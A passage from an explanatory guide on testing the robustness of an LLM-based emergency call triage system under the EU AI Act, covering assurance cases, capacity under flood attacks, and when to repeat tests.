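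A reviewer also needs to see how the evidence supports the claim. Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues recommend an assurance case for this in *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024). An assurance case is a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence and to possible counterclaims. Their example concerns prompts that draw harmful text from a model, but the method also applies to availability attacks. If the claim is that triage meets its deadlines under attack, one counterclaim would be that the prompts were written for an older model. The run without protective measures would be the evidence against that counterclaim. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues acknowledge that engineers still have to build these arguments by hand, so the arguments are hard to keep current.

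### When to test again

A test result can go out of date even if the software doesn't change. If the centre grows from 400 call-takers to 500, legitimate traffic rises from 20 to 25 requests a second. The four servers can handle 33.3 requests a second, and the flood in the test adds 8.3. The flood therefore leaves 15% of capacity free with 400 call-takers and none with 500.

The provider should also repeat the affected parts of the test after any of these changes:

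- a new or retrained model, which may write longer answers or respond to different attack prompts
- a new version of the serving engine, or new settings for memory, batches or scheduling
- fewer or different servers, or a lower limit on automatic scaling
- new rate limits, quotas or filters
- new sources of input, such as outside documents or tools
- a different fallback, or fewer staff to take over
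- publication of an attack that worked on a similar system

Not every change requires all 50 runs. A new fallback mainly requires the runs in which the model fails, while a new serving engine can affect every condition. In AESIA's promotion example, the supplier checks minimum speeds on development hardware after each revision of the algorithm. Before every release, it runs the full performance tests on hardware that meets the production specification.

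A new test is separate from a new conformity assessment, which the Act requires after a "substantial modification". This is, broadly, a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE, AI systems change often enough for this to matter, and the Commission's AI Office is working on guidelines. Article 96 obliges the Commission to issue them (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). Until it does, a provider can't be certain whether replacing the serving engine counts as a substantial modification. The provider should repeat the test either way, because Article 15(1) requires consistent robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life.

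If the provider runs triage on a hosted model, the model's supplier may update it without notice, so their contract should require enough warning to test each update. The provider can also send the same hundred recorded calls to the model every night and compare the length, speed and accuracy of the answers with those from the week of the original test.
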